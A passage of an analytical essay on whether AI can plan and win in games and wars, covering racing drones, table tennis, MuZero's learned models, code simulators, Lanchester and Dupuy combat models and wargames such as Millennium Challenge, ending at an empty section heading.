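Human pilots can still beat AI drones. In January 2026 Minchan Kim beat an AI drone from another team, TII Racing, in a best-of-nine final (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*). DroneDJ (2026) reports that the score was tied at four wins each when the AI drone clipped a gate in the last race. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes more recent work on drones trained for races with several competitors, including a human pilot.

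Table tennis depends more on the opponent, and Sony's robot, Ace, has reached a professional level. In April 2025 it won three of five matches against elite players but lost both of its matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026 Ace won at least one match against seven of eight professionals, including Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th among women, and the Olympic silver medallist Miu Hirano. Five of the nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires. In the other four, Ace won all its matches against Kihara and Hirano, half of its matches against another player and one in three against the fourth. Hirano thought it could reach the top ten among women but only about 50th place among men.

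Ace's simulator uses equations for the ball's flight and its contact with the table and racket, and adds learned corrections to them. Sony improved both the equations and the corrections using data from real matches. The team also needed examples of what good opponents do, which better physics would not have supplied. It had to play Ace against progressively stronger people to collect professionals' shots, which it then added to the training data.

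Air combat is the closest of these contests to war, but there is less public evidence about it. In August 2020 a Heron Systems program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, but in a simulator that gave the program perfect information about the other aircraft. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that by May 2024 an AI-controlled F-16 carrying the secretary had chased a crewed jet. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) counts 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights, using an infrared sensor to track the targets.

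Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights within visual range. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is testing AI pilots in converted F-16s and wants to extend their skills to combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. DARPA (2026) acknowledges "many hard questions" about how such systems would perform in the confusion of modern warfare, and gives no record of wins and losses against human pilots. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports the latest milestone, in which an uncrewed jet fired a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The test is an advance in hardware and weapons integration, but firing at a digital target is very different from fighting an enemy pilot.

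### Language models at the same games

Each of the systems above needed specialised training, but general-purpose language models can now play some of the same games without it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets any language model play full Diplomacy, including negotiation, with no extra training. Larger models played best, and smaller ones still played adequately. The experiments compared models with one another, so they don't show how the models would do in the league Cicero played in.

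Extra training may help. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned for no-press Diplomacy. The model played one power against six copies of an opposing program, and scored 23 per cent across a range of opponents that included a version of Cicero without its search. A player equal to its opponents would score about 14 per cent.

Language models have mostly played public chess and poker contests against each other. OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for eight general-purpose models in August 2025, beating xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final, though some earlier games ended because a model could not produce a legal move. That October, o3 also finished ahead of eight other models in the PokerBattle event. Both results are over a year old, so they are a poor guide to what the newest models can do, and neither event included human opponents.

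### What no system has dropped

The table sets the specialised systems against the conditions in the simulator objection. "Human data" means records of people playing.

| System | Simulator in training | Fixed rules | Agreed score | Human data | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess, shogi, Go) | Exact | Yes | Yes | None | Superhuman |
| Libratus and Pluribus (poker) | Exact | Yes | Yes | None | Superhuman |
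| DeepNash (Stratego) | Exact | Yes | Yes | None | Human expert |
| Ataraxos (Stratego) | Exact | Yes | Yes | None | Superhuman |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2) | Exact | Yes | Yes | None | Beat world champions in a restricted game |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | Exact | Yes | Yes | Recorded games | Top 0.2 per cent |
| Generals.io agent | Exact | Yes | Yes | None | Superhuman |
| Cicero (Diplomacy) | Exact for the board, none for conversation | Yes | Yes | 125,261 games | Top 10 per cent |
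| Swift and MonoRace (drones) | Approximate | Yes | Yes | None | World champion |
| Ace (table tennis) | Approximate | Yes | Yes | Opponents' shots | Professional |

The drones and Ace are good evidence that AI doesn't need an exact simulator to match the best people. An approximate one was enough when the developers could measure its errors and the errors stayed much the same from day to day. Errors in simulating air and gravity tend to be stable in this way, but errors in predicting an enemy may not be, because an enemy who learns that an AI expects a certain response has a reason to do something else.

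Every system had fixed rules and an agreed score. Some developers used other rewards during training, such as OpenAI's for gold or Swift's for progress towards a gate, but they could always check whether changing those rewards led to more wins. It is less clear that AI needs fixed rules and an agreed score. Nobody can hold a match without them, so the table could not include a contest that lacked them, even if an AI would have been good at it.

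Researchers have also removed the simplifying features only a few at a time. Ataraxos plays without knowing the identities of its opponent's pieces, but it has only one opponent and doesn't have to negotiate. Cicero negotiates with six other players, but all their armies are visible on the board.

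## Can an AI plan well inside a model it has learned?

The teams behind the racing drones and the table tennis robot started from equations that were nearly right. Nobody has such equations for a war, so an AI would have to learn much more of its model from data. Yoshua Bengio worried in 2018 that a learned model is very different from a true one when reality is complex. A year later, DeepMind's program MuZero matched AlphaZero while planning with a model it had learned.

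### How MuZero plans without the rules

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero from three functions, which they trained together as one neural network:

1. The representation function h turns the observations so far into a list of numbers called a hidden state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t).
2. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state, (r^k, s^k) = g(s^(k−1), a^k).
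3. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns move probabilities and a value, (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).

The index k is the number of imagined moves. MuZero applies h once, to the current position, and then runs almost the same tree search as AlphaZero, using g instead of the exact simulator. To look three moves ahead, it applies g three times.

A tree search uses only rewards, values and move probabilities, so the model needs to predict only those, and its hidden state does not have to describe the board. A model of a racing game, for example, can leave out the clouds in the background. Earlier systems were often trained to predict every pixel, which used much of their capacity on details that did not affect any decision.

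In training, MuZero takes a position from a finished game and applies g to the next five actions from that game. It then adjusts its parameters θ to reduce

Σ_k [ℓ(u_k, r^k) + ℓ(z_k, v^k) + ℓ(π_k, p^k)] + c‖θ‖²,

where k runs from 0 to 5 and each ℓ measures the gap between a target and a prediction. The targets are the actual reward u, the eventual result z and the search's move probabilities π. Board games have no rewards along the way, so there the reward term drops out.

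MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It set new records for average performance on 57 Atari games, beating the previous best method in 42 of them. It scored nothing, compared with a human tester's 4,753, in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested how much the trained program gained from searching longer. In Go, it kept improving with up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training, and kept pace with AlphaZero, which searches using the exact rules. In Atari, scores rose only slightly with extra search, levelled off at around 100 simulations per move and then fell a little. The researchers suspect that the Atari models were less accurate than the Go model. If so, the quality of a learned model limits how much an AI can gain from searching longer.

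### What the real game still supplied

MuZero's search didn't use the rules of the game, but its training still needed them. It learned by playing against itself, while an ordinary chess or Go program updated the position after each move and supplied the result at the end. Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1,000 TPUs for self-play in each board game.

The real game also supplied the list of legal moves at the start of each search. Deeper in the search, MuZero had no such list, but it had learned to give very low probabilities to moves that never occurred in its games. Its search could even continue after an imagined checkmate, but this did little harm because the network had been trained to keep predicting the same result from there.

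MuZero therefore planned with a learned model instead of the exact simulator, but it still needed the simulator for practice and for checking results. It also began every search from the true position, so an error in one search did not carry over to the next. Its results are strong evidence that planning can work with a learned model, but they are not evidence that an AI can learn such a model without a great deal of real experience.

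### Familiar moves and unfamiliar ones

Planning is most useful when it finds something better than what the agent already does. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found that MuZero's learned model was weakest at judging such alternatives. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for short sequences of actions with the rewards those sequences earned. An agent's model was less accurate for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training also misjudged the better strategies that the same agents found later.

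He and colleagues next removed the move probabilities that normally guide the search, so that it explored all actions equally. They also replaced the network's value estimates with random play inside the model, to isolate the model's contribution. The search then failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout, and did much worse in the pole task than the same search with the true simulator. With the usual guidance, planning helped in the pole and spacecraft tasks. The move probabilities keep the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate, but this limits how much the search can discover.

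Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, report more favourable results for board games. They trained an extra network to turn MuZero's hidden states back into images of the game. By the 20th imagined move the images were blurry, and some search trees contained impossible positions, such as a stone placed on an occupied point. More search still improved play in small-board Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game. The search averages many value estimates, and in Go some were too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancelled. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, however, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move.

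Both studies used much smaller training runs than DeepMind's, so the original MuZero's models were probably more accurate. But more training would not remove the underlying problem, because a model learns most about the situations in its data, and a new strategy leads to situations outside that data.

### How errors compound

An error at one step also changes the starting point for the next prediction. Suppose that each prediction is wrong by at most ε, and that a small difference between two situations can grow by a factor of at most L per step, including the effect of the player reacting to it. After n steps, the predicted situation is wrong by at most

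ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)).

If a model of a drone is wrong by up to 1 centimetre per step, and each step multiplies the existing error by at most L, then after 50 steps the error is at most 10 centimetres for L = 0.9, 50 centimetres for L = 1, and 11.6 metres for L = 1.1. A per-step error that is small enough for planning in a system that damps small differences can therefore be too large in one that magnifies them.

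A planner cares about these errors only if they affect the reward. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published a bound on that effect in 2002, and Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, extended later versions of it to cover models that also have to learn the reward. Suppose a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value, with γ below 1. Then, in simplified notation, a strategy's total reward in the model differs from its total in reality by at most

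[ε_r + γCε / (1 − γL)] / (1 − γ).

Here ε_r is the largest error in predicting a single reward, and C measures how strongly the reward depends on the situation. The bound holds only if γL is below 1.

For example, let each reward lie between 0 and 1 and let γ = 0.9, so the highest possible total is 10. Let C = 1 and both errors be 0.01. If L = 1, the bound is 1, a tenth of the highest possible total. If L = 1.1, the bound is 9.1, so a strategy with a total close to 10 in the model could have a total below 1 in reality.

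These are worst cases. Timor and colleagues checked the bound in 525 artificial settings. The real gap was about 65 times smaller than the bound in the median setting, but almost as large in a few. A planner can also limit the damage by checking the real situation often and replanning, as MuZero did before every move. This helps less with an irreversible decision, such as starting an invasion.

A search also tends to pick plans that the model overrates. Suppose a planner compares 10 equally good plans, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the plan it picks will look 0.15 better than it is. With 1,000 plans, the average overestimate is 0.32. A more powerful planner compares more plans, so it is better at finding plans the model overrates as well as good ones.

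MuZero could correct such mistakes easily. When it overrated a move, it played the move in a real game, lost, and learned from the result. An AI that has only records of the past can't test its choices this way.

### Learning from recordings alone

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tried to do without real practice altogether. Their system, Dreamer 4, appeared in September 2025 and learned to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make tools in an open world. Its data were 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, along with their mouse and keyboard actions. Training had three stages:

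1. A world model learned to predict the next frame of video, in compressed form, from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The system learned to imitate the players, and to predict rewards from events noted in the recordings, such as obtaining an item.
3. It practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model, starting from moments in the recordings, with a penalty for departing too far from the imitated behaviour.

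Like the move probabilities in MuZero's search, the penalty keeps the system away from behaviour that was rare in the world model's training data.

Hafner and colleagues then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 real games, each lasting an hour. The hardest goal was to find a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 found one in 0.7 per cent of games. It completed earlier steps more often, making a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of games and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent. A system built on Google's Gemma 3 model and trained to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent. Practice in the world model helped most with the hardest steps.

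Dreamer 4 was the first system to find diamonds in Minecraft by learning from recordings alone, but its success rate of 0.7 per cent is far from superhuman. Its designers also helped by dividing the job into smaller tasks and telling the system which to attempt next. Minecraft's rules also stayed the same between the recordings and the test.

People also tried to carry out 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They managed 14, compared with 5 in a large version of Oasis, the best earlier model that Hafner and colleagues tested. In Oasis, a player who placed a few blocks soon found large structures that nobody had built. But Dreamer 4's world model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed.

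Similar problems affect video world models that learn from a wider range of footage, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3. These models can generate many kinds of scene that a user can explore, but Hafner and colleagues report that they struggle with the precise physics of objects. The researchers could not test Genie 3 on their tasks because it accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button. Planning requires correct predictions of what an action will do, and a video can look convincing even when those predictions are wrong.

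Video may still be useful without a record of the players' actions. Dreamer 4 learned most of how its game works from video alone. When Hafner and colleagues gave it the actions for only 100 of its 2,541 hours of video, it predicted the effects of actions 85 to 100 per cent as well as it did with all the actions, depending on the measure.

The quality of the recorded play also matters. Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, trained world models on about two hours of expert play from each of 26 Atari games, and then trained players entirely inside those models. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, the players' median score in the real games was 0.77. The expert was a program that had needed hundreds of millions of steps of practice in the real games. Its recordings were useful because random play never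 reaches the later stages of some games, so a model trained on random play could not learn about those stages. For some games, a larger model trained on that game alone did worse, but a single model trained on all 26 improved with size on every game.

### Simulators written as code

A language model can also write a simulator as a computer program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and records of five plays of it. Gemini wrote a simulator in Python, which was tested on each recorded move to see whether it returned the recorded next position. Gemini revised the code until it passed every test or no attempts were left. A tree search then used the simulator to choose moves.

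Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write simulators for ten games, then used search to choose moves with them. They invented four of the games so that Gemini could not have seen them before. The search did as well as or better than Gemini choosing its own moves in nine of the ten games. In the five games without hidden information, the simulators were correct and the search played about as well as it did with the real rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model and a weak opponent, but because it also wrote the simulators, the comparison shows that it was more useful for writing them than for choosing moves.

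Unlike a neural network, correct code is as accurate on the fiftieth step as on the first. But it needs rules that somebody can write down, and complicated rules were hard to code correctly even for a card game. For gin rummy, which has a long scoring procedure, the code still failed roughly a fifth of its tests after 500 calls to Gemini. The player that used this code still beat Gemini, because Gemini played very badly and often forfeited.

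In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model* (2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues had a coding agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read a game's source code and write a program to play it. Across tests that included StarCraft battles and simple control tasks, these programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with much less practice. The source code is an exact simulator in readable form, so this method still depends on known rules.

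### A model can pass every test and still lose

Lehrach and colleagues tested their simulators against recorded games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows that a simulator can pass such tests and still not be good enough. The experiment used a small chess-like game in which each side tries to capture the other's general. If both generals survive for 100 moves, the side with more pieces wins. This rule decides about 2.5 per cent of games between random players but about half of games between competent ones.

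Aguilar Martín compared two players that used the same search. One planned with the full rules and the other with a simulator that lacked the extra rule. The incomplete simulator could pass every test on a sample of random games, and it was right about at least 98 per cent of the positions its planner considered. Yet the player using it had a win rate of 0.404 against the player with the full rules, counting a draw as half a win. When both players had the full rules, the win rate was 0.495. Each figure comes from 2,400 games.

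Aguilar Martín wrote the incomplete simulator by hand to isolate the effect of one missing rule. The problem also arose when a language model wrote simulators from rules that left out the same sentence. Nine of these 20 simulators passed every test, but players using those nine had a win rate of only 0.345.

The expected damage from an omitted rule follows a simple formula:

harm = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N.

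The play cost is the fall in win rate when the rule is missing. Rarity is the probability that a random game triggers the rule, so a rarer rule has a lower value. N is the number of random games in the test, so (1 − rarity)^N is the probability that no game in the test triggers the rule.

Take a play cost of 0.12 and a test of 40 games. If 10.7 per cent of random games trigger the rule, the test misses it with probability 0.893^40, or about 0.011, and the expected harm is about 0.001. If only 0.67 per cent of games trigger it, the probability of a miss is about 0.76, and the harm is about 0.092. Larger tests help, but slowly when the rule is rare:

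| Random games that trigger the rule | Harm with 20 test games | Harm with 40 | Harm with 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7% | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| 2.5% | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| 0.67% | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.070 |

A 99 per cent chance of catching the rarest of these rules would take nearly 700 random games.

Choosing better test games can expose a model's faults much faster than adding more games. In another small game, which Aguilar Martín designed to have this weakness, a faulty model passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but a program planning with it then lost every real game. Replacing one random game with a game by a competent player exposed the fault, but that player was a program planning with the true rules. Anyone modelling a real conflict would have to find expert examples without such a program.

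Examples did not help the language models repair the simulator, either. Aguilar Martín gave 54 real examples of the missing rule at work to two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and neither worked out the rule. When the written rules included it, the smaller model coded it correctly on the first attempt. Each repair experiment ran only once, and newer models may be better at inferring rules. If they are not, code simulators will be least reliable where people have never put the rules into words.

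### When the model has to predict an opponent

Unlike Minecraft, an enemy can adapt to an AI's predictions. MuZero faced an opponent in Go, but its model had to learn only what each move did to the game. MuZero then used search to work out the opponent's best replies, assuming the opponent wanted to win and had the same kinds of move available.

A model trained on records of a conflict mixes the opponent's habits into its predictions. If the opponent chooses action b in situation s with probability μ(b | s), the records teach the model

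P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b μ(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b).

More records give a better estimate of μ, the opponent's past strategy, but do not show how the opponent will respond to a new strategy.

Suppose a convoy can take a northern or a southern road each night, and the enemy can ambush only one. Over 1,000 nights, the enemy has ambushed the northern road 300 times and the southern road 700 times. A model fitted to these records gives the northern road a 70 per cent chance of being safe, so a planner using the model sends every convoy north. Once the enemy notices, it moves every ambush north, and no convoy gets through. If the planner tossed a coin to choose the road, convoys would be safe half the time whatever the enemy did.

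An AI that updated its model every night might do better than the coin if it noticed changes in the enemy's habits faster than the enemy noticed changes in its own. It could also practise inside the model against a simulated enemy that adapts. That would require the model to be accurate about strategies that neither side had used yet, and MuZero's model predicted unfamiliar strategies worst.

The simulators that Gemini wrote have a related limitation. When the search guesses an opponent's hidden cards, the guess only has to be possible, not likely. Lehrach and colleagues' method treats all of an opponent's legal actions as equally probable, so it doesn't make the inferences a good poker player would make from a large bet. Finance has the same difficulty on a larger scale, since traders react to forecasts and to one another. *World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues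 (2026), lists changing conditions and "reflexivity", the effect of beliefs about a market on the market itself, among the fundamental bottlenecks for world models in business and finance.

An adapting opponent can also make a rare rule matter more. Aguilar Martín measured how much omitting a rule hurt play against an opponent that used the full rules but was not looking for the other player's blind spot, and notes that a stronger opponent might exploit the omission more, or might never bring the rule into play. An enemy who discovered such a gap would have good reason to steer towards it, as the ring attack did against KataGo, so the situation's rarity in the records would offer little protection.

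## How well have wargames and combat models predicted real wars?

Armies have been building models of war for more than a century, so an AI would not have to learn one from nothing. A combat model is a set of equations or a program that computes the outcome of fighting from the forces, the terrain and other inputs. In a wargame, players make decisions, and an umpire or a combat model works out the results. Both can be wrong about the outcome of fighting, such as how many tanks a missile battery will destroy. A wargame can also be wrong because its players choose differently from the leaders they represent.

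Wargamers usually say they aren't trying to predict wars. They play to train officers, explore how a war might go or find weak points in a plan, and a game can do all of this without predicting the right winner. Self-play requires more accuracy because the program learns from the simulator's results, and each result is a prediction about real war even if the designers didn't intend it as one.

### Lanchester's equations

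The best-known combat models date from the First World War, when the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian officer Mikhail Osipov separately wrote equations for the losses in a battle. If soldiers can aim at individual enemies, each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

dB/dt = −rR and dR/dt = −bB.

B and R are the numbers of blue and red soldiers, and b and r measure how effective each soldier is. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives Lanchester's square law, under which bB² − rR² stays the same throughout the battle.

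Suppose 1,000 blue soldiers fight 500 equally effective red soldiers to the finish. With b = r = 1, the constant is 1,000² − 500² = 750,000, so √750,000 ≈ 866 blue soldiers remain when the last red soldier falls. Blue has lost about 134. Each red soldier would have to be four times as effective for Red to fight Blue to a draw.

Lanchester's linear law describes unaimed fire, such as shelling an area, where losses also depend on how many targets the area contains. Under this law, bB − rR stays constant, and Blue would finish the same battle with 500 soldiers, having lost as many as Red. In a third version, the log law, each side's losses depend only on its own size.

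In a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Stymfal (2022) traces the square law's use as the default model for large modern battles to 1954, when J. H. Engel fitted it to the battle of Iwo Jima. That battle was unusually simple, because it was fought on a small island where the defenders could neither retreat nor get reinforcements.

The equations do much worse on Kursk (1943) and the Ardennes (1944–45), two large battles with detailed daily records. R², the usual measure of fit, is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a model no better than guessing the average every day, and negative for a worse one. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the three laws fitted well or consistently beat the others. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, reported R² values from that work of about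 0.1 for Kursk and at most 0.3 for the Ardennes. In *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025), the square law's R² for German forces at Kursk is negative.

Another analysis of Kursk divided the battle into phases, such as attacks on prepared defences and withdrawal. According to Pincombe and colleagues, this raised R² to about 0.8 for all three laws, but assuming the average loss rate in each phase fit the data just as well. Knowing the type of fighting greatly improved the fit, and Lanchester's equations added almost nothing more.

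The Kursk records could also mislead anyone learning from them. Under the square law, a side that gains in relative numbers should suffer relatively fewer losses. At Kursk, the ratio of Soviet to German losses instead rose with the ratio of Soviet to German troops, with a correlation of 0.70. One proposed explanation is that commanders send more troops where they expect harder fighting. Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern, but the same problem can arise in records of any war. An AI that learned from them naively could conclude that reinforcements cause casualties.

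### Dupuy's scores

Trevor Dupuy, a retired US Army colonel and military historian, started from past battles and built a formula to match them. His Quantified Judgment Model gives each weapon a score for its lethality, adds up the scores and adjusts them for the circumstances. In outline, a side's combat power is

P = S × V × CEV,

where S is the strength of its weapons and V combines factors such as terrain, surprise and whether the side is defending. CEV, the combat effectiveness value, covers leadership, training and other human qualities. The side with the higher P should win.

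Suppose an attacker has S = 12,000 and V = 1, and a defender has S = 8,000 and V = 1.6 because of good fortifications. If their troops are equally good, the model predicts that the defender wins, 12,800 to 12,000. If the attacker's troops have a CEV of 1.2, it predicts that the attacker wins, 14,400 to 12,800. The predicted winner therefore depends on a modest difference in troop quality, which is hard to measure before a war.

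Dupuy developed the model on 60 engagements from the Second World War and then tested it on 21 others. *Validating Trevor Dupuy's Combat Models* (Lawrence, 2010) reports 95 per cent accuracy on those 21. Lawrence works for the Dupuy Institute, which sells the model's successor, but he is frank about the weakness of this test. It is unclear what the 95 per cent measures, and the figure seems to include corrections that Dupuy's team made after seeing the results. A 1979 test used 66 engagements, 31 of them new. The model's predicted winner was correct about 85 per cent of the time, with errors of up to 40 per cent for casualties and about 80 per cent for tank losses. The 85 per cent needs a benchmark, because if attackers won two-thirds of those battles, always picking the attacker would have scored 67 per cent.

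In 1996 the institute ran a fairer test, on 76 smaller engagements that historians had compiled for other purposes, without adjusting the model first. Some of the results were badly wrong. *Validating A Combat Model (Part V)* (Lawrence, 1997) reports problems in 7 of the 23 First World War runs, three of which were resolved only when one side was given a higher combat effectiveness value than it may have deserved. *Validating A Combat Model (Part VIII)* (Lawrence, 1997) describes the battle of Tu-Vu in Indochina, where the model predicted that the Moroccan defenders would hold out, with 140 casualties to the Viet Minh's 208. In fact the Viet Minh took the position and lost 1,200 of their 7,000 soldiers, while the defenders lost 250 of their 420.

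Dupuy's model probably beats Lanchester's equations at picking the winners of conventional battles. But it takes the commanders' choices and the quality of their troops as inputs, so it does little to predict who will fight, where, or with what plan. It is also one of the better-tested models. Lawrence wrote in 2010 that most combat models in use at the US Defense Department had never been validated.

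### The base of sand

The fullest critique of combat models came from people who built them. In *The Base of Sand Problem*, written for the research organisation RAND, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) argued that the Defense Department focused too much on faster computers and better displays, and far too little on whether its models were right. They named Dupuy as an exception because he made serious use of history on a small budget.

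They report that military organisations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one or matched the most senior officer's impressions. When policymakers asked in 1989 for the minimum number of divisions NATO needed to defend its front, analysts gave answers from 15 to 45 and did not at first acknowledge the disagreement. Simulations of ground combat computed losses in great detail but treated strategy and command as fixed stereotypes, although, judging by history, these matter at least as much.

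Davis and Blumenthal wrote that, historically, the raw ratio of forces bears no relationship to who wins, but that the results start to make sense once a model allows for terrain, preparation and fighting quality. Some of those values may be unknown until the war is over, so the models are sometimes better at explaining a battle than at predicting it. More than 25 years later, the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) still raised the same problem.

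### Forecasts that met a real war

The 1991 Gulf War was an early test of this criticism. In November 1990, when the United States was considering an offensive to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, Davis and Blumenthal found that most analysts' models dealt almost entirely with American defence. Public forecasts of American casualties were far too high. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution, who used a combat model, expected roughly 3,000 to 16,000. About 150 Americans were killed in action and fewer than 500 were wounded.

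Dupuy presented his own forecast to Congress in December 1990. Lawrence calls it the lowest and most accurate public estimate, and says that it differed from most others by a factor of about ten. This is only weak evidence for the model, because when losses fall below nearly everyone's expectations, the lowest forecast is the most accurate whether or not its method is sound. Some people also did well by other means. The Dupuy Institute cites an article by the political scientist John Mearsheimer, published on 15 January 1991, whose headline described the war as one the United States could win "decisively".

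Experts erred in the other direction on Ukraine. American intelligence agencies correctly warned that Russia would invade in February 2022, but General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian forces withdrew from around Kyiv about five weeks into the war. Milley's estimate may have relied little on any formal model, so it is stronger evidence against expert judgement than against combat models.

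In both wars, forecasters probably misjudged the armies' relative combat effectiveness, which Dupuy's CEV is supposed to measure. They overrated Iraq's army and underrated Ukraine's, so the same correction would not have fixed both forecasts. An AI with better information about morale, maintenance and training might have forecast either war better, though nobody has shown that it could have obtained that information.

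The most famous success came from the US Naval War College, where students repeatedly played out a naval war against Japan between the world wars. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, wrote that nothing in the real war had come as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. But he was writing years later, and the students had played many different versions of the war. If each of 100 games had only a 3 per cent chance of resembling what eventually happened, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one did, but nobody could have known in advance which one to believe. There is better evidence that the games helped the navy prepare. They helped persuade it that it could not simply sail across the Pacific and win one great battle, and would have to seize bases on the way.

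Before the battle of Midway in 1942, Japan's navy held a wargame in which several of its aircraft carriers were sunk. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2002), the umpires cancelled the sinkings because they didn't want to offend the senior officers who had planned the battle. Japan lost four carriers in the actual battle.

### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

Playing a wargame many times can at least show how far the result depends on the assumptions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran a game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times and published the results in January 2023. In most of the games, Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the invasion, though they typically lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. When the designers assumed that Taiwan fought alone, China won. The result also depended heavily on the use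 of American bases in Japan.

The share of American victories depends on how often the designers chose to play each set of assumptions, so it isn't the probability of an American victory. If they had made Taiwan fight alone in 20 of the games, China would have won most of them. The series instead offers conditional claims, such as that the defence fails without American help. These are more useful to a planner than one overall forecast, but they still depend on rules for missile accuracy and ship defences that no large modern naval war has tested.

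### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002 the US military held a $250 million exercise called Millennium Challenge to assess a new concept of fast, high-technology warfare. It combined computer simulations with live manoeuvres by some of its 13,500 participants. In a scenario set in 2007, a blue team of 350 people played the United States, and a red team of 90, under the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played a Gulf state that most people took to be Iraq or Iran. In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) quotes the general in charge, Buck Kernan, promising beforehand that the exercise was "free play" and that Red could win.

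Blue began with an ultimatum whose last demand was surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. Red sent sensitive orders by courier and used flashing lights to control aircraft at take-off, so that Blue could not listen in. Red fired missiles from land, merchant ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats packed with explosives rushed Blue's fleet. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and, by Zenko's account, sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, in five or ten minutes.

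Real paratroopers and marines were waiting to rehearse an invasion and were available for only 36 hours, so Kernan told the controllers to refloat the ships. Van Riper's own account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), says that the controllers ruled only four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and that they based their figures on the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue the exercise.

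More interventions followed:

- The controllers changed the rules for night operations twice in two days, ending with a version in which Blue could start a fight and Red could not.
- They forbade Red to fire on the transport aircraft carrying the landing force, and ordered it to put air defences where Blue could destroy them.
- They refused Red permission to use its chemical weapons.
- When Blue could not gather enough force to take four disputed islands, they had the defenders of two of them surrender.

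From 29 July, the exercise's director bypassed Van Riper and sent instructions to his chief of staff. Van Riper soon stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser. Blue went on to achieve most of its objectives.

Senior officers denied at the time that anyone had rigged the exercise. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, which the public did not see for years, calls it the "most extensive and realistic assessment" of the military's concepts to date. But the report also states that the controllers constrained Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted" and that rule changes may have helped Blue. The Pentagon released a censored version of Van Riper's account even later, in 2024, eleven years after a researcher asked for it (National Security Archive, 2024).

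Van Riper's victory was not a reliable forecast either. A fault in the simulation left some of Blue's missiles unable to shoot down air-launched missiles. This does not explain the disaster, because the number of ships lost fell by only one when an expert removed all the hits by air-launched missiles. The fleet also started inside the Gulf, because the controllers had not let Red interfere with its arrival. The attack did serve the purpose of a wargame by showing that Blue's plan had a serious weakness under those conditions. Blue's commander, B. B. Bell, agreed and later set up at least 20 red teams.

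### Language models as players

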